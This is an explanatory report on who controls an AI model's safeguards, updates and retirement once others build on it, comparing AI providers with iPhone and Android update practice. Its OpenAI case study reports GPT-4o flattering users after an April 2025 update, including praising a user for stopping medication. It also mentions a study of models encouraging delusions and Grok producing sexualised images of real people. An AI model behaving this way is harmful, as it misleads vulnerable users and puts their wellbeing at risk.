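# Who controls an AI model's safety settings and updates once others build on it: integrated and licensed providers compared

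## What a provider can control and how models reach products

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. The provider is the company that trains a model and first makes it available. Some products come directly from the provider, while others come from a downstream developer, a company or person who builds a product on a model that someone else trained. A shop's chat assistant and a bank's search tool may therefore use the same model, and their users may never have heard of its provider.

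If a model starts giving dangerous answers inside another company's product, whether the provider can find out, correct the fault or switch the model off depends on who holds the weights, who owns the product and who hosts the model, meaning who runs it on their computers and answers each request. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes between developers, hosts and application providers, and notes that one company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Companies can also easily split these roles. For example, Duolingo owns Duolingo Max, a language course that uses OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, on its Azure servers.

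### The path of a request

When a customer asks a hardware shop's chat assistant about drain cleaner, for example, the shop's software receives the question first. It adds instructions the shop has written about tone and permitted topics, which the customer never sees. It then sends everything through an API, a connection that lets developers send requests to a model that stays on the host's computers. The host may filter both the request before it reaches the model and the answer the model produces. The shop's software can also check the answer before the customer reads it.

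Trained behaviour consists of the refusals and habits that training put into the model itself. It shapes the answer as the model produces it, and is copied with the weights. A runtime safeguard is a filter or monitor outside the model that checks requests and answers while the model runs. Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for developers who use its Gemini models, makes the same distinction, describing the filters as a barrier against harmful output that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. The host can remove the filter without changing the model, and copying the weights to another computer does not copy the filter.

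Hosts leave some of these safeguards to the customer. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, which are always active and cannot be modified, and filters that each customer configures. Google's *Safety settings* adds that the adjustable filters are off by default because the model is safe enough without them for most uses. Its example of a developer who might adjust them is a video-game maker, who may accept more dangerous content in dialogue. A developer who changes nothing therefore gets the trained behaviour and the fixed protections, and anything stricter is the developer's decision. In this report, "safety settings" means the trained behaviour, the runtime safeguards and the options a customer may change.

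The product's owner can add to these layers more easily than it can take away from them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that add their own safe-mode settings on top of a model. It also describes a retailer whose chatbot refuses sensible questions about cleaners or BB guns because the underlying model's safety mechanisms block the subject. Our hardware shop could have the same problem, and might only be able to reword its instructions or choose another model.

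The usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a model, does not itself block requests. A forbidden request goes through unless the model refuses it or a filter stops it. The policy takes effect only when somebody notices the breach and acts against the account.

Real products often send one question through this loop several times. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for company systems, lists five steps, each with its own prompt to a model: checking safety, classifying what the user wants, rewriting the query, answering it and formatting the answer. A host reading its logs would then find several separate prompts for one question, and one of them may be the developer's own safety check.

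### The five powers

Control over a model in use consists of five powers: seeing how people use the model, setting safeguards, changing the version, withdrawing access and enforcing the terms. A provider can have some of these powers without the others because their requirements differ.

To see how a model is used, a provider needs access to logs, the records of requests and answers. According to Stein and colleagues, the application's developer receives its users' data, and the host receives and processes it too. Users and developers often expect privacy from the host, which may still process the data anonymously for safety monitoring. A provider that is not the host sees only what the host or the developer passes on. Even the host has a partial view, because a request may not show who typed it or what the product did with the answer.

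Which companies can set a safeguard depends on whether it is trained into the model or applied at runtime. To change trained behaviour, a company needs the model's weights and the means to train them. To apply a runtime safeguard, it needs only access to the text in readable form. Both the host and the product's owner have this access, so two or three companies can apply safeguards to the same request.

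Changing a model's version means replacing the running copy, which the host controls. A provider that has given a copy away can publish a better version and urge everyone to install it, but the old one runs until its holder replaces it.

A host can withdraw access to a model by cancelling one customer's credentials or by retiring the model for everyone. OpenAI, for example, classifies its models as active, deprecated (OpenAI has announced the model's retirement, but it still works) or shutdown (the standard API no longer accepts requests for it). If the weights are on someone else's machine, the provider can end the contract, but the copy will keep working unless someone built in a way to disable it.

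A provider's ability to enforce its terms depends on its other powers. It has to learn of a breach, have a contract with the offender or with a company that has one, and have a sanction it can impose. If it can read the logs and cut off the account, it can act alone. Otherwise it depends on tip-offs, the cooperation of whoever hosts the model, and ultimately the courts.

### From the provider's own product to open weights

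Models reach users through six arrangements, ranging roughly from the provider keeping control of everything to the provider publishing the weights.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who hosts | Who owns the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own product | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| API customer | Provider | Provider | Downstream developer |
| Cloud reseller | Provider; the cloud company may run a copy | Usually the cloud company | Downstream developer |
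| Partner licence | Provider, and the partner if the licence includes a copy | Provider, partner or a cloud company | Partner |
| Copy inside a customer's closed network | Provider, with a copy inside the network | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who runs them | Anyone who builds on them |

A provider may rent the servers that run its own models, as Stein and colleagues note OpenAI does, but it still counts as the host because it decides what runs there. When a developer uses a cloud reseller, its requests go to the cloud company, and its contract may be with that company too. Partner licences vary the most of the six arrangements, since one may include the model's weights and another only a connection to the model. The owner of a closed network has cut it off from the public internet, so requests, answers and logs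 stay inside unless the owner lets them out.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though a licence may still set conditions. Stein and colleagues note that developers often run these models on rented cloud servers, where a company still receives the usage data. People can also run them on their own hardware, which makes it difficult to collect data at scale because there are so many small hosts.

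Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, changes the model's weights, but a firm can have a model fine-tuned without receiving a copy of it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the provider supplies the base model and the computing power, the downstream firm supplies specialised data, and the customised model reaches its users as a hosted service.

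An integrated provider trains the model, runs it and owns the product the user sees. In a licensed structure, someone else builds the product, runs the model, or both, under terms the provider sets. Only the first row of the table is integrated. The other five are all licensed but have little else in common, so a finding about "licensed models" from one row may be false of another. For example, the provider behind an API still hosts every request, while the provider of an open-weight model may not know who hosts it. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) makes a related point about the last row, treating openness as a relation between firms that can leave different kinds of control downstream. It gives the example of Meta's LLaMA models, which are free to download and reuse commercially, with some limits.

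Firms also fit into several rows at once. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, the broadest attempt to chart them, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, gathered more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships described, which covered about 9,700 organisations. Under OpenAI alone they record IBM, which rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance, which reaches them through a Microsoft Azure licence. In both chains another company stands between the provider and the product. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 matched the source on every point, and most of the rest had sources they could no longer check. However, public documents leave out private deals. The dataset also records the type, direction and status of a relationship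 but not what the contract allows, so it shows that two firms are connected but seldom which of them could switch the model off.

### Why a new version is more than a patch

A new model version usually replaces the old one, whereas a security patch for a phone or browser normally repairs a particular fault and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. A model update can therefore change behaviour anywhere in the product, including in places that worked well. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an update to a base model can introduce new errors into a product whose owner does not know about the change and cannot reverse it.

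In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how performance changes between model versions. They ran each of 900 test items 50 times on three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name in the request. An item counted as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on instruction-following rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the items got reliably worse. All nine comparisons included both gains and losses. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same benchmark fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under scoring that allows small formatting errors. A human reader might never notice such errors, but software that expects an exact format could break on them.

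These shares are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary product, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were still inconsistent and passed over several popular ones where too few items varied. The effect is not new. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) reports that switching from one early OpenAI model to another made a toxic-comment classifier much worse and changed which of two prompts worked better.

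Developers therefore have to test again, which takes time. At the software firm Tursio, the first move to a new model took a couple of months, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025), and a couple of weeks once the firm had a routine. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system at Verint that runs on a cloud model and handles 5.3 million chats a month. It reports that such replacements happen about every 12 months. Verint's team ruled out two candidate models because they could not keep to the required output format, but several candidates answered more accurately than the old model, and the old prompt worked better with the new models than the team had expected.

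Developers usually guard against model updates by version pinning, which means staying on a fixed version when a newer one exists. Their code names a dated snapshot of the model instead of an alias that the provider can point at a new one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias "chat-latest" follows whichever model is current in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Many developers do not pin. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned 692 open-source projects and flagged unpinned model calls in 381 of them, or 55%. When they checked a sample by hand, about one flag in seven was wrong, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

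Customers can pin a hosted model only for as long as the host allows. A provider can also retire a model from different channels at different times. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT that August, with no change to the API. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it.

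Kim then studied how developers respond to the notice, using public code changes that moved projects off retired models. He estimates that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Not all of those projects had broken. Among the late changes that two reviewers confirmed as genuine, 40% were repairs to a running product and 45% looked like planned work. Longer notice seems to help, but not reliably. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, about one in seven changes came late, compared with 86% for a Claude model with 60 days' notice. But 97% came late for an OpenAI preview model with six months' notice. In 94% of the projects, developers had to edit the source code because the model's name was written there instead of in a settings file.

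A developer that holds the weights faces none of these deadlines. It can keep the same version for years, and the provider's safety fixes reach its product only if it installs them.

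## iPhone and Android updates

Phone makers have long faced a similar choice with Android. Google develops this operating system, the software that runs a phone and its apps, and other companies build it into phones they sell under their own names. When Google fixes a security flaw, those phones usually stay exposed until their makers pass the fix on. Apple designs both the iPhone and its operating system, iOS, and sends updates to the phones itself. Apple therefore resembles an integrated provider, while Google mostly works like a licensed one, although it also sells its own phones. Both arrangements have existed for many years, so we can compare their results as well as their contracts.

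### How a fix reaches a phone

Suppose that someone finds a flaw in Linux, the open-source software at the core of Android. Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, traced the route a fix takes from there:

1. The Linux developers publish a corrected version, and Google builds it into Android. On average, 137 days passed between a Linux release and the first Android version that contained it. This figure covers whole releases, so it does not show how quickly Google handled urgent fixes.
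2. The chip maker supplies drivers, the code that lets Android operate the phone's hardware, and may have to adapt them to the new version.
3. The phone maker, which sees Google's code before the public does, combines it with the drivers and its own changes. It then tests the result on each model it still supports.
4. The network operator may ask for further changes and run its own tests before the update goes to its customers, although some phone makers skip this step and send updates directly.
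5. The user downloads the update and restarts the phone.

A delay at any of these steps holds up the fix for everyone further along. Thomas and colleagues counted about 300 phone makers and 1,460 network operators in their data. Google shipped 28 significant versions of Android between July 2011 and July 2015, but the researchers saw 1,270 different versions on people's devices.

An iPhone fix may also start outside Apple, because Apple uses open-source code and parts from suppliers. Apple then adapts the fix, tests it on its iPhone models and offers it directly to iPhones on every network, without waiting for another phone maker to produce a version. Users still have to install the update or leave automatic updates on, so even Apple does not fully control which version a phone runs.

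### Exposure to known flaws

To find out how much these delays mattered, Thomas and colleagues used data from 20,400 Android devices whose owners had installed a research app. The app recorded each device's Android version every day, and the researchers checked those versions against 11 critical flaws that affected Android devices of every make.

On average, 87.7% of the devices were exposed to at least one of these flaws between July 2011 and July 2015. The average device received 1.26 updates a year. The 87.7% leaves out devices that might have received a fix without a change in their version number, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher, because the researchers counted only 11 flaws and their sample seems to have had more up-to-date phones than Google's figures did. Exposed phones were not necessarily attacked.

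The study did not include iPhones, but it did include Google's Nexus phones. Google developed these with other manufacturers and sent the updates itself. To compare them with other Android phones, the researchers gave each group a score out of ten:

$$\text{score} = 4f + 3u + \frac{6}{1+e^{m}}$$

Here *f* is the share of devices free from known critical flaws, *u* is the share running the newest version seen on any device in the group, and *m* is the average number of known flaws that no device in the group had a fix for.

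| | *f* | *u* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus phones | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 5.17 |
| Other Android phones | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 2.70 |

The nearly equal values of *m* suggest that fixes first appeared in the two groups at about the same pace. The groups differed in how many phones then received them. Nexus buyers may have been keener on updates, which could explain part of the gap. Google needed to control the updates to get better results, but it did not need to be the sole manufacturer, since other companies helped make the Nexus phones. Nexus phones were still exposed 61% of the time.

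Thomas and colleagues also examined whether users caused the delays by ignoring updates. Half the phones of a given model had a new version within 30 days of its first appearance on that model. Across Android as a whole, a new version took 350 days to reach half of all devices. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before the update reached users, and the researchers concluded that phone makers were the main bottleneck. They did not have enough data to measure how much each network operator added to the delay.

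Differences between phone models support the same conclusion. The researchers saw 49 versions on the Galaxy Nexus, while one HTC model received one update in early 2012 and none afterwards. Buyers could not easily tell which phones would be supported, so phone makers had little commercial reason to spend money on updates.

### What the phone makers told the regulator

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. In May 2016 it ordered eight phone makers, including Apple, Google and Samsung, to explain how they handled security updates. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the FTC asked for detailed data on phones sold since August 2013, the flaws that affected them, and whether and when the companies had fixed those flaws. The FTC also drew on a parallel inquiry into network operators.

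The resulting FTC report, published in February 2018, found that phones went without important fixes either because nobody issued an update, because approval and delivery took a long time, or because users did not install the updates they were offered.

Customisation was a large part of the problem. Because phone makers adapt Android to each device, one update could require dozens or hundreds of separate modifications and tests, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that the whole process could take years. Companies that controlled their own operating systems avoided much of this work, so they tended to promise longer support. This is the closest the FTC's findings come to directly comparing integrated and licensed phone makers, but it covers only promised support and does not show how quickly each fix arrived.

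TechZone360's *FTC's Mobile Security Updates and Recommendations on Mobile Device Security* (2018) quotes figures from the FTC report. About a quarter of the devices received support for less than a year, and shops sold some devices after support had ended. Phone makers fixed many flaws within 250 days but took much longer to fix many others.

Phone makers also decided case by case what to fix. Orrick's *FTC’s Report on Mobile-Device-Security-Update Practices* (2018) lists factors they considered, including the phone's age, price and popularity, the cost of support and the severity of the flaw. Two people with the same phone could get different support if they used different network operators. Many companies did not keep regular records of their updates, which limited what they, and probably the FTC, could learn from past delays.

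### How quickly new versions spread

More recent figures still show a large gap between iPhones and Android phones, although its size depends on who is counting.

| Version | Released | Date of count | Share of devices | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26 | September 2025 | 7 June 2026 | 79% | Apple |
| iOS 27 | September 2026 | Start of November 2026 | 16.3% | TelemetryDeck |
| Android 16 | June 2025 | Early December 2025 | 7.5% | Google |
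| Android 16 | June 2025 | End of November 2025 | 35.5% | TelemetryDeck |

Apple counts devices that used its App Store on a particular day. Its June figures, reported in MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026), also show iOS 26 on 86% of iPhones introduced in the previous four years. Another 11% of these phones were running iOS 18, the version immediately before iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18* (2026).

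Google counts devices that access its Play Store. Android Authority's *Android 16 is off to a strong start* (2026) reports a 7.5% share for Android 16, and heise online's *New numbers on version distribution* reports 19.3% for Android 15, released in 2024. Together, the two newest versions of Android had a smaller share (26.8%) than the newest version of iOS alone. Apple's count came nine months after the release of iOS 26 and Google's only six months after Android 16, but Android 15 had been available for more than a year.

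The analytics firm TelemetryDeck found a much higher share for Android 16 in *Android Version Market Share in 2025* (2025). Its figures come from a different set of devices, so they aren't directly comparable with Google's, but they suggest that Google's count may be a poor guide to the phones used with a particular group of apps.

The Android 16 release shows how phone makers contribute to the delay. According to NoypiGeeks, Google's Pixel phones got the update first, Samsung began its upgrades in September 2025, and several other makers followed later that autumn.

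iPhone owners can also be slow to update. TelemetryDeck's figures for iOS 27, published in Dotekomanie.cz's *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27* (2026), show that 74.6% of iPhones were still on iOS 26 several weeks after the new version came out. Dotekomanie.cz suggests that many owners were putting off the update, perhaps because of software problems in the new release. Apple can offer a new version to everyone without waiting for another phone maker, but it still needs people to install it.

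These figures don't directly measure security, because phones on an older version may still receive security fixes, and some parts of Android can change without the version number changing.

### How Google regained some control

Google has reduced its dependence on phone makers partly by changing how Android is built. By 2015 it was updating some of its components through Google Play Services, background software that many Android apps rely on. Thomas and colleagues point out that these automatic updates bypass both the phone maker and the network operator. They also cite earlier work which found that automatic updates moved 97% of users of Google's Chrome browser to the latest version within three weeks.

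Play Services could not replace the deeper parts of the operating system, where Android was closely tied to the chip maker's code. The chip maker might therefore have to do new work for a new version of Android before the phone maker could start. Project Treble, which Google introduced with Android 8 in 2017, put a stable boundary between Android and the chip maker's code, so phone makers could install a newer Android without changing that code. This made updates cheaper to produce, but the phone maker still had to build, test and send them.

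Google went further with Project Mainline, which split some parts of the operating system, such as those that handle media files and secure connections, into separate modules starting with Android 10 in 2019. Google can update these modules through its Play system on supported phones without waiting for the phone maker to release a new version of Android. It still cannot directly update the chip maker's drivers or the phone maker's own software.

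Treble therefore helped phone makers update the Android version, which they still controlled, while Play Services and Mainline let Google update particular components itself. The adoption figures do not capture this second change well, because a phone that still runs Android 13 may have recent versions of the modules Google updates alongside old code that only its maker can replace.

Google also used contracts to influence what phone makers did with Android. Much of Android is open source, so a company can change it and build a phone with it without Google's approval. But the company needs a licence to include the Play Store and Google's other apps, and a phone without them is much harder to sell in many countries. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), phone makers could license the Play Store and Google Search only if they promised not to sell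 devices with versions of Android that Google had not approved.

These anti-fragmentation agreements helped keep Android phones compatible, so an app written for one would work on another. They did not solve the update problem by themselves, because a phone maker could sell only approved versions of Android and still be slow to deliver a security fix.

### The competition case

The European Commission began investigating Google's Android agreements in April 2015, according to PPC Land. In July 2018 it decided that Google had abused its dominant position and fined the company about €4.34 billion. As the Court of Justice of the European Union explains, the Commission objected to three kinds of agreement:

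- Phone makers had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser to get a licence for the Play Store.
- They had to promise not to sell devices running unapproved versions of Android to get the licences for Google Search and the Play Store.
- Phone makers and network operators received a share of Google's advertising revenue if they did not pre-install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

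In September 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about the revenue-sharing agreements, upheld the rest, and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026, ending the case.

The Court accepted that the anti-fragmentation agreements were liable to limit the market for incompatible versions of Android and so strengthen Google's dominant position. It also held that the General Court was entitled to reject Google's justifications for them. This is a serious problem for any dominant company that wants to control a licensed product through its contracts, because a term that keeps versions consistent can also keep competitors out, and it may be unlawful even if the company has good technical reasons for it.

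The ruling concerned a dominant company, and the Commission treated the agreements as parts of one strategy to protect Google's search business, so the ruling does not make every compatibility requirement illegal. AI providers that decide which developers may use their models could face similar questions if they became dominant enough. Apple did not need anti-fragmentation agreements because it does not license iOS to other phone makers.

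### Where the comparison fails for AI models

The phone evidence suggests that fixes reach more people when the company that writes them can also deliver them. But faster delivery is not always better for AI models. A security patch is meant to repair a known flaw without changing anything else, while a new model may change behaviour that a product depends on.

Phone patches can also be incompatible with existing software. Thomas and colleagues describe an Android flaw that let attackers insert code into apps through web traffic. Google released a fix in December 2012, but it required changes to both Android and the apps. In June 2015, 25.7% of the phones connecting to the Play Store were still vulnerable. Developers could at least identify the function that had changed and search their code for it, which they cannot do when the change is a new AI model.

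The FTC encouraged phone makers to issue security fixes separately from new features. Orrick notes that bundled updates take longer to test and that some people avoid them because they do not want the new features. The host of an AI model can similarly change a runtime safeguard, such as a filter, without changing the model. But if the problem is in the trained behaviour, a filter may only hide some of its effects, and correcting it takes a new version of the model.

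Low adoption of an update is harder to interpret for AI models than for phones. It is usually a bad sign if most phones lack a security patch months after its release. When most developers are still using an older AI model, some may have neglected the update, but others may have tested the new version and found that it made their product worse.

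## Providers that run their own products

OpenAI is the integrated provider of ChatGPT and holds all five powers over it, so it does not need another company to pass on its changes. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew the update within a week. OpenAI later published an unusually detailed account of both decisions, so readers can separate the time it took to decide from the time it took to act.

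### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 and had already changed the model's personality and helpfulness several times. It began releasing another update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the new version as more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes".

Users found that ChatGPT praised them and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that when one user told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication, it replied that it was proud of him. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

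The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write several answers to a prompt, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like an answer, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

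An invented example shows how such a signal can change the result. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on approval. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and approval for 10%, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though nobody asked for it.

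OpenAI has not published the real weights. Its early assessment was that the update combined several changes, including changes to memory and the use of feedback, that each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour and asked experienced staff to talk to the model. It also ran safety tests, which could block a release but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of ChatGPT users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

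The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test may have been especially unhelpful because it shared a weakness with the new training signal. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, training on their approval will reward flattery, and the flattering model will then look successful in the test. Testing the update on more users would not have solved this problem.

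As Fortune pointed out at the time, OpenAI also had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI therefore had a rule, a warning from its own testers and complete control over the release, but it had no test for sycophancy that would stop the release if the model failed.

### How the reversal reached users

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded by 26 April that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended.

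Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host adds to each conversation. The change quickly reduced much of the harm but left the model's weights as they were. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that instructions alone could not easily undo sycophancy once training had put it into the weights. On Monday, OpenAI began replacing the model with the previous version of GPT-4o.

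The replacement took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, and users did not have to install anything. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and Altman expected paying users to follow later that day.

The rollback ended about five days after the release began, and the replacement took only one of those days. OpenAI spent most of the remaining time finding out what was wrong and deciding what to do. Unlike with Android, no other companies could delay the fix, so the speed of the response depended mainly on how soon OpenAI recognised the problem.

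OpenAI used three of the five powers in this case. It saw the complaints and usage data, changed the instructions and replaced the version. It could also have withdrawn GPT-4o altogether if it had no good version to restore. Enforcing its terms would not have helped, because the customers had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a release, to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before everyone else.

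### The versions developers used

Developers whose code used either a pinned, dated version of GPT-4o or the general name "gpt-4o" did not receive the April update. The general name was an alias for a version from August 2024, according to a reply in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. It still pointed to that version at the time of a later thread, *Where can I check the model alias updates?* These developers avoided the flattering model without doing anything, but they also missed the improvements OpenAI had made in ChatGPT since August 2024.

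Another alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", pointed to the current ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI offered it so developers could test recent improvements. The Decoder reported during the April release that the alias still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, so developers who used it probably received both the flattering version and the rollback. OpenAI's account of the incident covers only ChatGPT.

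A developer may not get the behaviour that ChatGPT users see, even with the same model version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the API models that OpenAI provides for reproducing its behaviour. The researchers wrote 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience, and another AI model, Kimi K2, then played a vulnerable user for 20 turns. They ran each conversation with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, which made 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply for faults such as flattery and for helpful behaviour such as disagreeing with the user.

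GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as in ChatGPT, where it directed the user to outside help 40 times as often. Kirgis and colleagues assume that the underlying models were the same and suggest that extra layers in ChatGPT, such as filters and system instructions, can change the answers. If so, OpenAI's own product had protections that a developer would not have received with the model.

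GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, behaving somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, so the provider's own product is not always the safer one. The study used only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores). One API model also reversed its behaviour when the researchers retested it two months later, so a developer who had checked it once could have been wrong about it by then.

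In the same study, GPT-4o in ChatGPT still scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour, even though OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. Rolling back an update removes what it added, but also restores any faults the earlier version had.

OpenAI has since used its control of ChatGPT to override a user's choice of model. In October 2025 it announced that it would send sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user seems acutely distressed, to GPT-5 Instant, which it had retrained for the purpose. It would do so even when the user had selected certain other models. A developer could build something similar into its own product, but would have to detect the distress and choose the second model itself.

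### Two timetables for retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It restored the model for paying users after they protested. Some had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and others told OpenAI they needed more time to move their work.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time on 13 February, and this time the removal lasted. OpenAI said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

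API customers had different dates, which depended on the version they used.

| Where people used GPT-4o | Notice given | End of access | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| API, May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 92 days |

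The first two rows describe nearly the same retirement. The API alias existed to match the model in ChatGPT, and access to the two ended within four days of each other. OpenAI told developers 72 days before it told ChatGPT's users. At the time of the developers' notice, an OpenAI spokesperson stressed that it applied only to the API, and VentureBeat reported that the company had announced no date for ChatGPT.

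OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks) until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than other ChatGPT users. OpenAI has also given individual users more notice of some later retirements. In May 2026 it announced 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

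OpenAI moved existing ChatGPT conversations to newer models automatically, so users could carry on but could not keep the old model. API developers, however, have to test a replacement and change their code before the shutdown. That is a good reason to give developers longer notice, although the longer notice did not help ChatGPT users who had come to rely on GPT-4o's manner.

API customers also did not always get the six months' notice they might have expected. The August and November 2024 versions look like ordinary releases, but OpenAI gave only three months' notice, its minimum for specialised variants, and did not cite safety or compliance as a reason. OpenAI alone set both timetables, including the minimum notice and the exceptions to it.

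If the January date holds, developers will have had access to a version of GPT-4o for 11 months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI held the weights and ran the model for both ChatGPT users and developers, so it could have ended access for both groups on the same day.

### Fast action still needs a decision

OpenAI handled a later incident more smoothly. In early June 2025, it released a version of another model, o4-mini, meant to improve the length of its answers. Its automated monitoring then detected more content flags, which are alerts for possibly unsafe material. OpenAI announced a rollback less than a week after the release. The monitoring already covered this kind of problem, whereas the main warnings about GPT-4o's flattery had come from expert testers and users.

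OpenAI took longer to correct a simpler mistake in 2026. On 10 January it reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent on answers in two settings, and accidentally did the same in a third, called Extended. It restored the Extended setting on 4 February, 25 days later. OpenAI has not said when it first noticed the error, so the delay may have come from slow detection or a slow response. It did not need anyone else to install the correction.

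xAI had the same advantages around January 2026, when its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on the social network X. The company held all five powers over Grok on X, but that did not prevent the images. User feedback would also have been a poor guide to the harm. The person who asked for an image might be pleased with it, while the person it showed might never have used Grok. A provider that judges its product by the reactions of its users could miss such harm entirely, even with full access to its own logs.

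Integration therefore let OpenAI's decisions take effect in ChatGPT sooner, but OpenAI still had to notice the problem and decide that it mattered. A downstream developer that tests a new version before adopting it may find a fault that the provider missed, and can refuse the update. ChatGPT's users could complain about the April update, but they could not keep the previous version while OpenAI investigated.

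### One mistake for every user

Central control also spreads mistakes quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the flattering version finished rolling out in two days. OpenAI had not updated the fixed versions that some developers used, so those developers were not affected.

The number of people affected is only part of the cost, because a bad version can also last longer where updates are slow. One rough measure multiplies the users who have the faulty version by the days they keep it:

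$$\text{exposure} = \text{users affected} \times \text{days until the fix}$$

Suppose two products have a million users each. The first product's provider moves everyone to a faulty version and replaces it after four days, which gives four million user-days of exposure. Only 10% of the second product's users adopt the faulty version, but they keep it for 60 days, which gives six million. The first product has less total exposure even though ten times as many users are affected. If its provider took seven days to replace the faulty version, its exposure would be higher than the second's, at seven million user-days.

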